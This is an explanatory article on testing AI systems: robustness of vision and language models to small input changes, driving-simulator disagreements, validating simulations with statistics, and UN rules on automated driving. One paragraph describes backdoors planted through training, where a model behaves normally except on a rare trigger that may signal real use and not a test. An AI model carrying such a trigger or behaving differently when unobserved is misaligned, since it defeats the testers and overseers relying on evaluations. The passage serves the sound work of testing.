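Ordinary changes to an input can disrupt an AI system even without an attacker. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta. These models turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs use, for example to classify the picture. The researchers applied nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found the models "generally non-robust". The edits also made the programs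 that relied on the models' output less accurate.

Even moving a picture slightly can change the label a classifier gives it. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports tests of XCiT-Nano, a small image classifier, on pictures shifted by whole pixels. A random shift changed the label of about one picture in six. The classifier labelled 70.4% of the unshifted pictures correctly, but only 50.9% when the testers chose the worst shift for each picture. A redesigned version scored 70.5% on unshifted pictures and 69.9% on the worst shifts, so better design can remove most of this weakness. The weakness matters for driving because the picture from a moving car shifts by at least a pixel between most frames.

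### Small differences that grow

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) points out that planning errors accumulate in a closed loop. Mathematicians use the term *sensitive dependence* when tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later.

Suppose the car starts 1 mm further left in one simulated run than in another, and the gap between them grows by 10% every tenth of a second. After five seconds the gap is 1.1^50, or about 117, times as large, which is about 12 cm. After ten seconds it would be nearly 14 m, if nothing stopped it. The two runs can end quite differently even though the gap never jumps in a single step. The growth factor L also depends on the length of the test, rising from 117 for a five-second scene to nearly 14,000 for a ten-second one, so passing many short tests is little evidence of how the system will behave on long journeys.

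A good controller shrinks small differences. If it corrects a tenth of the gap at every step, a difference of one millimetre falls to about 0.005 mm in five seconds. The same loop may enlarge differences at some moments and reduce them at others, so testers need to know when it does each. For example, a lane-keeping system may correct every small drift on a straight road, but at a fork a difference of one millimetre may change which branch it takes.

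Language-model agents also work in a loop. An agent that opens the wrong file at its third step reads different text, which affects every later step.

### Failures in unexpected places

The flare in the braking car example produces a *small isolated failure region*, surrounded by configurations that pass. Testers tend to miss such regions because they expect danger to increase steadily, so they test the hardest case and assume that the easier ones are safe.

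Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, give an example in which that assumption fails. They tested seven driving systems in CARLA while changing one thing at a time in small steps. In one series, a vending machine and two waste bins stood at the edge of an open road and reached further into the lane with each test, up to 1.09 m. TFv6, a learned driving system, stopped and wouldn't pass in 20 of its 36 runs. It stopped even at the mildest settings, where nothing stuck out into the lane, and passed cleanly in every run only at the deepest setting. The researchers suggest that it reacted to the clutter rather than the obstruction. The failure region wasn't small, but a tester who tried only the hardest setting would have missed it.

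Someone who controls part of a model's training can also create a failure region on purpose, by teaching the model to behave normally except when its input contains a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase or a sticker on a road sign. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them. Testers can't realistically find any but the simplest triggers by guessing. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^16 four-word phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 317 years. The trigger might also be a sign that the model is in real use rather than in a test.

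Random tests may suggest that failures are very rare, but the person who planted the trigger can cause one at will. For example, an enemy who planted a trigger that makes a system fail when the sun is at 12.5° can attack at that moment.

### Inputs with no natural distance

Arguing from nearby tests requires a measure of how far apart two configurations are. The difference between two heights of the sun is easy to measure, but there is no obvious measure for text. "Do not delete the files" and "Do now delete the files" differ by one letter and mean opposite things. "Leave the files where they are" shares few words with the first instruction but asks for much the same result. A tester who counts changed letters will therefore judge the two opposite instructions to be closer than the two similar ones.

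Behaviour can also change abruptly from one object to another. Bulat and colleagues placed fourteen objects, one at a time, half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 m of free road beside each. TFv6 passed twelve of them cleanly in all 36 runs, including a plastic table, a trampoline and a dog house. With a vending machine or a plastic chair, it stopped in four runs out of six. A tester couldn't have predicted this by interpolation, because there is no scale on which a plastic table is closer to a trampoline than to a plastic chair.

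Language models turn words into numbers internally, and a tester could measure distances between those numbers. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a model as a mathematical function and analyses it with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a change in output from the function's slope. But such estimates are reliable only for small enough changes, and the change from one word to another cannot be made smaller.

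### How much wording matters

The best-known evidence on wording comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the marks that separate parts. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews later work, mentions a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wordings for the larger Llama-2-70B-chat.

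In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this variation between prompts comes from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, or search its reply for a fixed form of words, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can count as wrong. The researchers gave seven models the same questions in twelve prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the usual scores were about as steady as the judge's.

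This is good evidence that poor scoring produced much of the instability in earlier results, but wording still affects some individual answers. To check the judge, people marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all twelve templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions, and its answers to the rest were either all right or all wrong. On a set of especially hard science questions, nearly half were inconsistent. The average score hardly changes because answers that become wrong are offset by others that become right.

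Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested more capable models. They asked for the letter of the chosen answer, so the scoring didn't depend on comparing probabilities. Then they altered the questions without changing what the correct answers were, and recorded the largest drop within each group of alterations, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
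|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Extra characters at the start or end | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

These drops are far smaller than 76 points, even though each is the worst in its group. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly steadier. The three most damaging changes to words lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

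Rewording a prompt may change a model's score even on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key that could explain the change. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of creatures that language models invent, includes a test of five rewordings of its prompt. One model's average score was 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. But each model gave only ten responses to each rewording, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

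### Chance

Identical runs can also give different results. Often this is deliberate, because language models usually pick each next word at random, weighted by the probabilities they assign to the possible words. A setting called *temperature* controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the top-scoring word, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, though in practice it sometimes doesn't.

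*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how the answer to a prompt can depend on how many other people's requests arrive at the same moment. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition.

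The resulting differences are minute, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change which word ranks first when two scores are close. In tests on several types of chip, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation for words with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8. So chance matters most when the model is already close to an abrupt change in output. One changed word can then alter the rest of the answer.

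Simulators can add variation of their own. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one CARLA test with the same settings, they got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

Romanou and colleagues calculated that differences in how a question was worded accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in whether the commercial models answered correctly. But they ran each version of a question only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance, and they treat their figure as an upper limit.

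### Telling the cases apart

Testers can distinguish most of these cases by repeating the same configuration and by testing points in between.

| Kind of change | Repeating one configuration | Testing points in between |
|---|---|---|
| True jump | Same result each time | The drop stays the same size however close the points are |
| Steep slope | Same result each time | Intermediate margins appear |
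| Growth in a closed loop | Same result if the simulator repeats exactly | Runs start alike and drift apart |
| Isolated failure region | Same result each time | The system passes again further on |
| Text or type of object | Same result if chance is excluded | There may be nothing in between; other versions show the spread |
| Chance | Results differ | Passes and failures are mixed throughout |

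The tester should first repeat the runs at each height. Suppose the braking car fails 30% of the time at both 12° and 12.5°. With one run at each height, the tester has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing a pass at 12° and a failure at 12.5°, although the failure rate is the same at both. With ten runs at each, the chance of seeing ten passes at 12° and ten failures at 12.5° is 0.21^10, or about one in six million.

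Repeated tests must vary whatever varies in real use. Sending a prompt ten times to an otherwise idle server may give ten identical answers that a busy server wouldn't reproduce. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a more realistic method, measuring accuracy at temperature zero under twelve runtime configurations.

Once chance is ruled out, the tester can try the midpoint between a pass and a failure, then the midpoint of whichever half still contains the change. Ten steps narrow a gap of half a degree to about 0.0005°. If the margin still drops by 9 m across that gap, L is at least 18,000 metres per degree. The margin could be falling along an even steeper slope rather than jumping, but the difference hardly matters for planning tests. The method finds only one edge of the flare band, and only after a test has landed inside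 it.

A driving experiment by Bulat and colleagues shows how much repetition it takes to find where behaviour changes. They narrowed the gap between two parked cars in twelve steps, from 3.64 m to zero, and tested each width three times. A scripted reference driver always went through at 3.26 m and always stopped at 3.02 m. TFv6 gave mixed results at some widths, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve and estimated that it switches from going to stopping at 2.82 m, with a 95% interval from 2.59 m to 3.06 m. The data don't show whether TFv6 switches sharply at a width that varies between runs, or gradually becomes less likely to go as the gap narrows. Three runs per width are few for this purpose, because a car that fails one time in five will pass all three about half the time.

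### When an average is enough

Performance averaged over many inputs often changes smoothly even when each case changes abruptly. Dünkel and colleagues define one failure point for each picture, such as the amount of snow at which the classifier's answer goes from right to wrong. Accuracy at a given amount of snow is the share of pictures that haven't yet reached their failure point. It declines gradually if the failure points are spread out, but drops abruptly if many of them coincide, as they did for cartoon style.

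Suppose a fleet of braking cars has cameras mounted at slightly different angles, so each car has its own 0.4°-wide flare band somewhere between 5° and 25°. At any sun height well inside that range, about 2% of the cars fail. The average margin is 0.98 × 7.5 − 0.02 × 1.5, or 7.32 m, and it barely changes with the height of the sun. About forty test results would predict this average very well, but they wouldn't show which cars would hit a pedestrian at 12.5°.

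An average is enough when the decision depends on the total and no single failure is very harmful. A company choosing between two translation models can reasonably rely on their average quality, provided that the test documents resemble its own and nobody is choosing inputs to make the model fail. It should still average over several prompt wordings, because Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The consistency of rankings also depends on how answers are scored. On the science questions that Hua and colleagues used, the correlation between rankings under different prompt templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for four open models once a language model judged the answers.

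Averages can show that a type of change matters without showing at what point it becomes dangerous. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each ordinary driving route with one that differs in a single respect, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. Leading driving systems succeeded 22.8% less often on average on the changed routes. A tester would have to vary how far an obstacle reaches into the lane to find the distance at which a system fails.

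When an AI system can kill someone or delete a company's records, its individual failures matter more than its average score. A less safe system can even have a higher average. When the gap between parked cars was too narrow to pass, a driving system called SimLingo hit the cars in all 12 runs and received a mean driving score of 52.2. The three systems that stopped every time received between 37.8 and 40.6, because the score also rewards progress along the route.

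## When a simulation's results can be trusted

A simulated test of the braking car is useful only if the real car would do the same thing, whether that is stopping or hitting the pedestrian. So far we have assumed that the car's simulator is perfect. Real simulators are not, so testers have to find out which results they can rely on, and for what.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) divides checking whether a simulation can be trusted into three parts. *Verification* means checking that the programmers built the simulation they meant to build. If the design calculates braking distance as the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, verification should catch a program that leaves out the "twice". *Validation* means checking that the simulation represents the real world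 closely enough for its stated use. A program might apply the braking formula correctly but assume a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² when the real road is wet and allows only 5 m/s². *Accreditation* means officially certifying that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

The purpose matters because no simulation matches reality in every respect. Suppose a simulator makes every stop 1 m too long. Testers can still use it to find out which of two software versions stops sooner, because the error cancels out, but not whether a car would clear a pedestrian by half a metre. For operational tests, the department therefore requires a new accreditation for each new use, though testers can build on the earlier evidence and focus on what has changed.

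The guidebook recommends a nine-step procedure from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the department. Testers first write down the intended use, choose which outputs to compare, identify which conditions might affect them, and decide how large a difference they will accept. They then work out how much data they need, refine the simulation against real tests, verify it, measure the remaining differences and judge whether it is good enough. The order matters because testers who set the acceptable limit after seeing the differences can always make it wide enough for the simulation to pass.

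Testers also need something to compare the simulation with, which the department calls a *referent*. It ranks referents from 1 to 9, with expert judgement at 1, laboratory tests of components at 3, hardware-in-the-loop tests at 6 and data from real operations at 9. The "model validation level" is a score from 0 to 9 that combines this rank with how well the simulation agrees with the referent and how much of the intended use the comparison covers. The score can't exceed the rank of the best referent, so a simulator that agrees perfectly with expert judgement scores at most 1. Because the score pools many conditions, a simulation can score well and still be badly wrong in a narrow range of them.

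### Comparing simulated runs with real ones

The most direct way to compare a simulator with reality is a *matched run*. For example, testers drive a real car at 12 m/s towards a dummy pedestrian 25 m away, and it stops 9.0 m short. They then simulate the same configuration, and the simulated car stops 9.4 m short. The real distance minus the simulated one, −0.4 m, is the simulator's error in that configuration. The configurations that testers have checked with matched runs make up the simulation's *validation domain*.

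With several real and simulated results, testers can compare the averages using a t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. But averages can agree when the results don't. A simulated car might always stop 7.5 m short, while the real one stops anywhere from 4 m to 11 m short. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions instead. For every possible margin, it takes the share of real runs at or below that margin and the share of simulated runs, and finds the largest gap between the two shares. With m simulated and n real runs, the gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about

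1.358 × √((m + n) / (m × n))

With 1,000 simulated runs and 20 real ones, the results must differ by 31 percentage points to reveal an error in the simulation. Twenty real runs will therefore expose only large errors, however many simulated runs there are.

Pass-or-fail results carry even less information. In one of the guidebook's examples, 8 of 22 simulated trials and 1 of 4 real trials succeeded. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, shows no significant difference between these rates. But it would also have shown none if 3 of the 4 real trials had succeeded, about twice the simulator's rate (the p-value would be about 0.28, far above the usual threshold of 0.05). If testers treat "no significant difference" as proof that a simulation is valid, an inaccurate simulation is more likely to pass when they run fewer trials.

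An *equivalence test* removes this perverse incentive. Testers start by assuming that the simulation is off by more than they can accept, and they need enough data to rule that out. Suppose they will accept an average error of up to 0.5 m either way, and the errors in 20 matched runs average 0.1 m, with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. The 90% confidence interval for the average error runs from −0.13 m to 0.33 m, which is within the limits, so the simulation passes. With the same average and standard deviation from four runs, the interval would run from −0.61 m to 0.81 m, and the simulation would not pass.

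A simulation may have an acceptable average error but be accurate on dry roads and wrong in rain. Testers can check for this by fitting one statistical model to all the results, whose inputs include rain, speed and whether each result is real or simulated. They can then see whether the gap between real and simulated results changes with the conditions.

Some simulations predict a probability of success instead of a definite pass or fail. Their predictions need to be *calibrated*, which means that about 60% of the runs given a 60% chance of success do succeed. They also need *discrimination*, which means that real successes are more common where the predicted probability is higher. In an invented example from the Department of Defense, 1 of 3 runs succeeded at a predicted 30%, 8 of 14 at 60%, and 5 of 6 at 90%, which is reasonable on both counts. A simulation that predicted 61% for all 23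 runs would match the overall success rate but be useless for telling which runs would fail.

### Checking the parts and the whole

Engineers can also validate a simulator's components separately, for example by measuring the real brakes on a test rig or comparing simulated pedestrians' walking speeds with recordings of real ones. Separate checks help because errors in different components can cancel out. Suppose the simulated brakes are too strong, which shortens a stop from 15 m/s by 1 m, and the simulated reaction is 0.067 s too slow, which lengthens it by 1 m. A matched run at 15 m/s will show the correct stopping distance. At half the speed, the brake error falls to 0.25 m, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, but the reaction error falls only to 0.5 m, so the simulated car stops 0.25 m too far. For similar reasons, the department advises testers to compare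 the whole course of a run, such as the speed at each moment, and not just a summary.

Simulated cameras are harder to check, because a picture that looks right to people can still mislead the software. A better test is to run the car's own tracker on matched real and simulated pictures and compare how soon it detects the pedestrian in each. The result can change with each version of the software, since a new network may be affected by a flaw in the simulated pictures that didn't affect the old one.

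A simulation made of accurate components can still be inaccurate as a whole, because the real car's computer may fall behind when the simulated one doesn't. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook lists inaccurate timing among the things that make simulations of machine-learning systems difficult to validate. According to the guidebook, any test that doesn't run the actual software on its intended processors is liable to miss important failures. Whether the armed forces can run the actual software depends partly on their contracts, because they must buy the right to use a supplier's software in their own simulators.

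### The same tests in two simulators

If two simulators both represented reality accurately, they would agree with each other. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) checked whether two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, agreed. They tested PeVi, a system that uses a camera to warn drivers about pedestrians but doesn't brake. The researchers built nearly the same scene in both simulators: a straight road with no buildings, and one pedestrian crossing from the right. They varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed.

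In each simulator, a search program looked for collisions and near misses, and the researchers collected 400. They called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. By this definition, 57% of the PreScan scenarios and 59% of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios were unsafe. The simulators seem to agree, but these percentages come from two different sets of scenarios. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator:

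| Simulator that found the scenarios | Unsafe there | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan but safe in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were no longer near misses because the car and the pedestrian passed further apart. In the other 45, PeVi now detected the pedestrian. Another 38 scenarios were safe in PreScan but unsafe in Pro-SiVIC.

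The failures also followed different patterns in the two simulators. In PreScan, most of PeVi's failures occurred when the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, most depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only shared pattern was that PeVi failed in every scenario at 72 km/h or above. Engineers using only one simulator could have spent months fixing a weakness that didn't appear in the other.

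The simulators would probably disagree less in ordinary traffic, because the search program favoured the closest encounters, where a small difference in how a pedestrian moves can change the verdict. The researchers also used releases from 2018 and 2019, so the percentages may not apply to current versions. But they had simplified the scene to bring the simulators' results closer together, and on a busy street the results could differ in many more ways. Nobody can tell which simulator was right without real trials.

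Borg and colleagues recommended testing in more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes a way to combine results from two general-purpose simulators when testing lane-keeping software, giving priority to failures on which the simulators agree. The combined results predicted failures on a digital twin better than either simulator alone. But a digital twin is also a simulation, so this is weak evidence about real roads. Two simulators can also agree because they have the same flaw, such as leaving out lens flare.

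*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares a small-scale physical car with its digital twin. The researchers found important differences in how the two behaved and failed, even though the twin was faithful. They also identified tests that developers could skip on the physical car, either because the outcome was the same in both or because the software's uncertainty in simulation helped to predict what the physical car would do. A full-sized car on a public road may differ from its simulation in other ways, so its developers would need to check which test results carry over from simulation to the road.

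### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A simulator doesn't have to be accurate to be useful for estimating an average, provided that testers can measure its error. They run a large number of simulations and make a smaller number of matched real runs. Then they calculate

estimated real success rate = simulated success rate + average of (real − simulated) over the matched runs

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose the car succeeds in 93% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 matched runs, the real car succeeds 90 times and the simulated one 92 times. The average difference is −2 percentage points, so the estimate is 91%.

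The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however large the bias is, as long as the testers choose the matched runs at random from the same operational profile as the rest. But the correction is estimated from 100 runs, so it adds some error, the size of which depends on how often the simulated and real results of a run differ.

If the true success rate is 90%, 100 real runs alone give a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. In the combined estimate, each difference is 0 when simulation and reality agree, and 1 or −1 when they don't. If a small share d of runs disagree, the differences have a variance of about d, and the standard error is about √(d / 100):

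| Method | Standard error | Real runs alone needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real runs alone | 3.0 points | 100 |
| Combined, 10% disagree | 3.2 points | 90 |
| Combined, 5% disagree | 2.2 points | 180 |
| Combined, 2% disagree | 1.4 points | 450 |

These figures leave out the simulated average's own chance error, which is only 0.3 points with 10,000 runs. At 2% disagreement, the simulator is as useful as 350 extra real trials. At 10%, the testers would do slightly better by ignoring it.

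The break-even point is the success rate times the failure rate, here 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. It falls as failures become rarer, to about 0.1% for a car that fails once in a thousand runs. Even a simulator that agreed with reality on 98% of those runs would make the standard error about four and a half times as large if it were added to the estimate.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a robot arm that picks up objects. Its method, SureSim, adds a confidence interval that remains valid for small samples. The researchers used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D copy of each from a single photograph. They scored each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

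One control program had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. Across 60 matched objects, the correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which cut the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For π0, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had trained further on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the number of real trials needed fell by a little over 20%. In the π0 test, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations, because more simulation can't reduce the uncertainty in the correction.

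That π0 test used four starting positions for the object. When the researchers left out the most difficult one, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. Simulation distinguished a hard position from an easy one, but didn't predict which objects the robot would drop in the easy positions. A high correlation over a wide range of conditions may therefore not hold within a narrower range, even with the same robot and simulator.

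Badithela and colleagues tried to make the matched trials agree. For each real starting point, they ran 20 simulated ones within a 2 cm square and averaged the scores, so that a tiny error in placing the object couldn't determine the result. They took their extra simulated objects from a separate digital library, which they filtered to resemble the real collection. The statistical guarantee assumes that both sets of objects come from the same population, so its reliability depends on how closely they resemble each other. It also applies only to the robot's average score.

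### Chains of simulations

Developers often have several simulations that differ in cost and *fidelity* (closeness to the real world). For the braking car, the cheapest is the stopping-distance formula. A more detailed program might simulate the tyres and suspension but assume that the software always reacts in 0.5 s. The next levels are a simulator that renders camera pictures for the real software, a hardware-in-the-loop rig, and a test track.

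A fast simulation's results can be corrected in steps, first against a more detailed simulation and then against the real car. Suppose 100,000 runs of the fast simulation give a success rate of 94%. In 2,000 matched runs, the detailed simulation's success rate is 2 percentage points lower than the fast one's, and in 100 matched runs, the real car's is 1 point lower than the detailed simulation's. The corrected estimate is 94 − 2 − 1, or 91%. Most of the runs use the fast simulation, and the real runs only have to correct the last error, which is ideally the smallest.

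Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that contractors, development testers and operational testers in weapons programmes have separate aims and test at different levels of realism, which makes their evidence hard to combine. They argue for integrating that evidence throughout development.

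*Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation by Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), describes a way to choose which simulation to run next. Testers assign a probability that the system meets each requirement and update it after every test using Bayes' rule. They choose the tests expected to remove the most uncertainty for their cost. They stop when the uncertainty, measured as entropy with a maximum of 1, falls below 0.01, which means they are about 99.9% sure either way. In an example with a program that detects vehicles at a simulated roundabout, the method cut the cost of testing by 41%.

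The 99.9% depends on how far the testers already trust each simulation. A simulation with a fixed reaction time of 0.5 s can never produce the delay that flare causes, so a million passes in it are no evidence that the delay won't happen. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook cites advice to use more realistic simulations to check the simplifications in simpler ones. In this case, testers would use rendered pictures to check whether the reaction time stays at 0.5 s. Testing still has to end with real trials, since a hardware rig fed with pictures from a flawed simulator will inherit the flaw.

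### Right on average, wrong about every failure

Suppose the braking car's simulator reproduces the flare perfectly except that its position is off by half a degree. The real car fails when the sun is between 12.3° and 12.7° above the horizon, but the simulated car fails between 12.8° and 13.2°.

| Height of the sun | Real margin | Simulated margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12° | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 12.5° | −1.5 m | 7.5 m |
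| 13° | 7.5 m | −1.5 m |
| 13.5° | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |

If all heights from 0° to 90° are equally likely, both cars fail 0.44% of the time and have the same distribution of margins, with an average of 7.46 m. No t-test or Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could therefore detect the error, even with a billion runs. The simulator's result is correct at 99.1% of heights, but it misses every real failure, and all the failures it reports are false.

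Testers who run the simulator at whole degrees will now see a collision at 13°. If they test the real car on a track with the sun at 13°, the car will stop safely. They may then dismiss the collision as a fault in the simulator, even though the real car fails when the sun is half a degree away from that height. A single real run at the same setting isn't enough to dismiss a simulated failure, so testers should also try nearby sun heights.

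The combined estimator won't help either. Simulation and reality disagree at 0.89% of heights, which is twice the break-even point for a failure rate of 0.44%. The simulator's average is exactly right, but using it makes the standard error about 40% larger than with real runs alone.

Matched runs can reveal the error only if at least one falls in either band. Testers who chose sun heights at random would need about 336 matched runs for a 95% chance of that. Checking the cause would be much easier. In a laboratory, they could move a bright lamp past the camera and compare where the flare appears in the real and simulated pictures. The half-degree error would be visible at many lamp heights, not only those at which the flare covers a pedestrian. However, they would have to suspect that flare matters before they could think of this test.

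### Regions without real data

To validate a simulation, testers compare it with reality in some configurations and infer that it is accurate in others, so validation has the same gap between tested and untested cases as testing itself. A footnote in the Department of Defense's AI guidebook says that the statistical methods for working with small amounts of live data cannot validate a simulation in regions where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear.

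Engineers can extrapolate from a nonlinear relationship if they know its form. Suppose the simulator assumes a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² but the real brakes achieve only 7. At a speed of s metres per second, the real car needs s²/14 metres to stop and the simulated one needs s²/15. The simulator's error is therefore s²/210 metres, which is 0.12 m at 5 m/s and 0.48 m at 10 m/s. Engineers can use the braking formula and matched runs at those two speeds to predict an error of 1.07 m at 15 m/s without driving that fast.

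The flare error does not follow such a curve. With the simulated flare half a degree too high, the real margin minus the simulated margin is zero at almost every height, −9 m in the real failure band and +9 m in the simulated failure band. Matched runs at 0°, 10°, 20° and so on would all show zero error, so any reasonable curve through those points would also predict zero error at 12.5°. Repeating the runs would only make the testers more certain of that prediction.

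Here, the argument from nearby tests depends on a limit on how fast the simulator's *error* can change, not on how fast the margin can. If the simulator put the flare at exactly the right height, its error would be zero everywhere, even though the margin jumps by 9 m. Simulation can therefore reveal abrupt behaviour that a few real tests would miss. But the testers can't know that the jump is in the right place, or that the simulator hasn't left out another, unless they have real data there or some other good reason to trust the simulator.

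The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook relies on experts to judge how far to trust a simulation in conditions that nobody can test live. That is reasonable for brakes, whose physics the experts understand, but less so for a trained network. The guidebook also suggests changing a simulation's inputs slightly and checking that the results change by "correspondingly small and predictable" amounts. For most physical equipment, a sudden jump in the results would suggest a bug. But an accurate simulator of the braking car would fail this check at 12.3°, and an engineer who smoothed out the jump would remove the result that the testers most needed to see.

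## How standards and regulators judge a simulation

A regulator has to decide, largely from the carmaker's documents, whether a simulator's results count as evidence that a car is safe. According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), the United Nations regulations on emergency braking, automated lane-keeping and driver assistance allow virtual tests if the manufacturer validates them against physical ones. Newer rules extend this to systems that do all the driving.

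### What the new UN rules ask of a simulation

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving: UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Manufacturers must submit a *safety case*, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The evidence must come from a mix of virtual, track and real-world tests.

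Manufacturers also have to show that their simulations are credible. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a paragraph added to the Global Technical Regulation just before the vote requires them to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs that make up a simulation) and identify its limitations. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London of rFpro, which sells driving simulators, writes that the draft also requires manufacturers to record their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results.

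For the braking car, the stated scope might be stops from up to 15 m/s on dry city streets in daylight, and the listed limitations might include snow and worn brake pads. That scope would stop the manufacturer from using the simulator to support a claim about motorways. But manufacturers can list only the limitations they know about. If the simulator misplaces the lens flare but every matched run agrees with the real car, the manufacturer has no reason to list flare as a limitation.

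The draft doesn't say how accurate a simulation must be. London says that a simulation's quality must be proportionate to the risk, and thinks the drafters avoided a fixed threshold because accuracy depends heavily on how users set the simulation up. A single threshold would be hard to apply to both a stopping-distance formula and a rendered city, but without one, two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same simulator.

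### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, despite WP.29's vote. It belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) sent the text to these countries and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force the same day. It won't apply in countries that have objected or said they don't intend to apply it. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was about a month away.

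The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, which includes the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says that after a vote under that agreement, each country is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own rules, and must explain in writing if it decides that it can't. The text doesn't bind manufacturers in a country until that country adopts it.

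Officials are also writing guidance on how to interpret both texts. WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the regulation may take effect before its guidance is ready. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a May 2026 draft says it covers ways to assess a simulation's credibility "without introducing new obligations".

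### Coverage and the gaps between tests

Regulation No. 185 does address untested configurations, under *coverage*, meaning how fully the tests represent the situations a vehicle will meet. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant passages. Manufacturers must explain how they chose scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD [operating domain] and its boundaries", and which metrics and targets they used. They must also use appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space, the range of speeds, distances and other values that can vary within a scenario. Assessors then judge the coverage of the virtual, track and road tests together.

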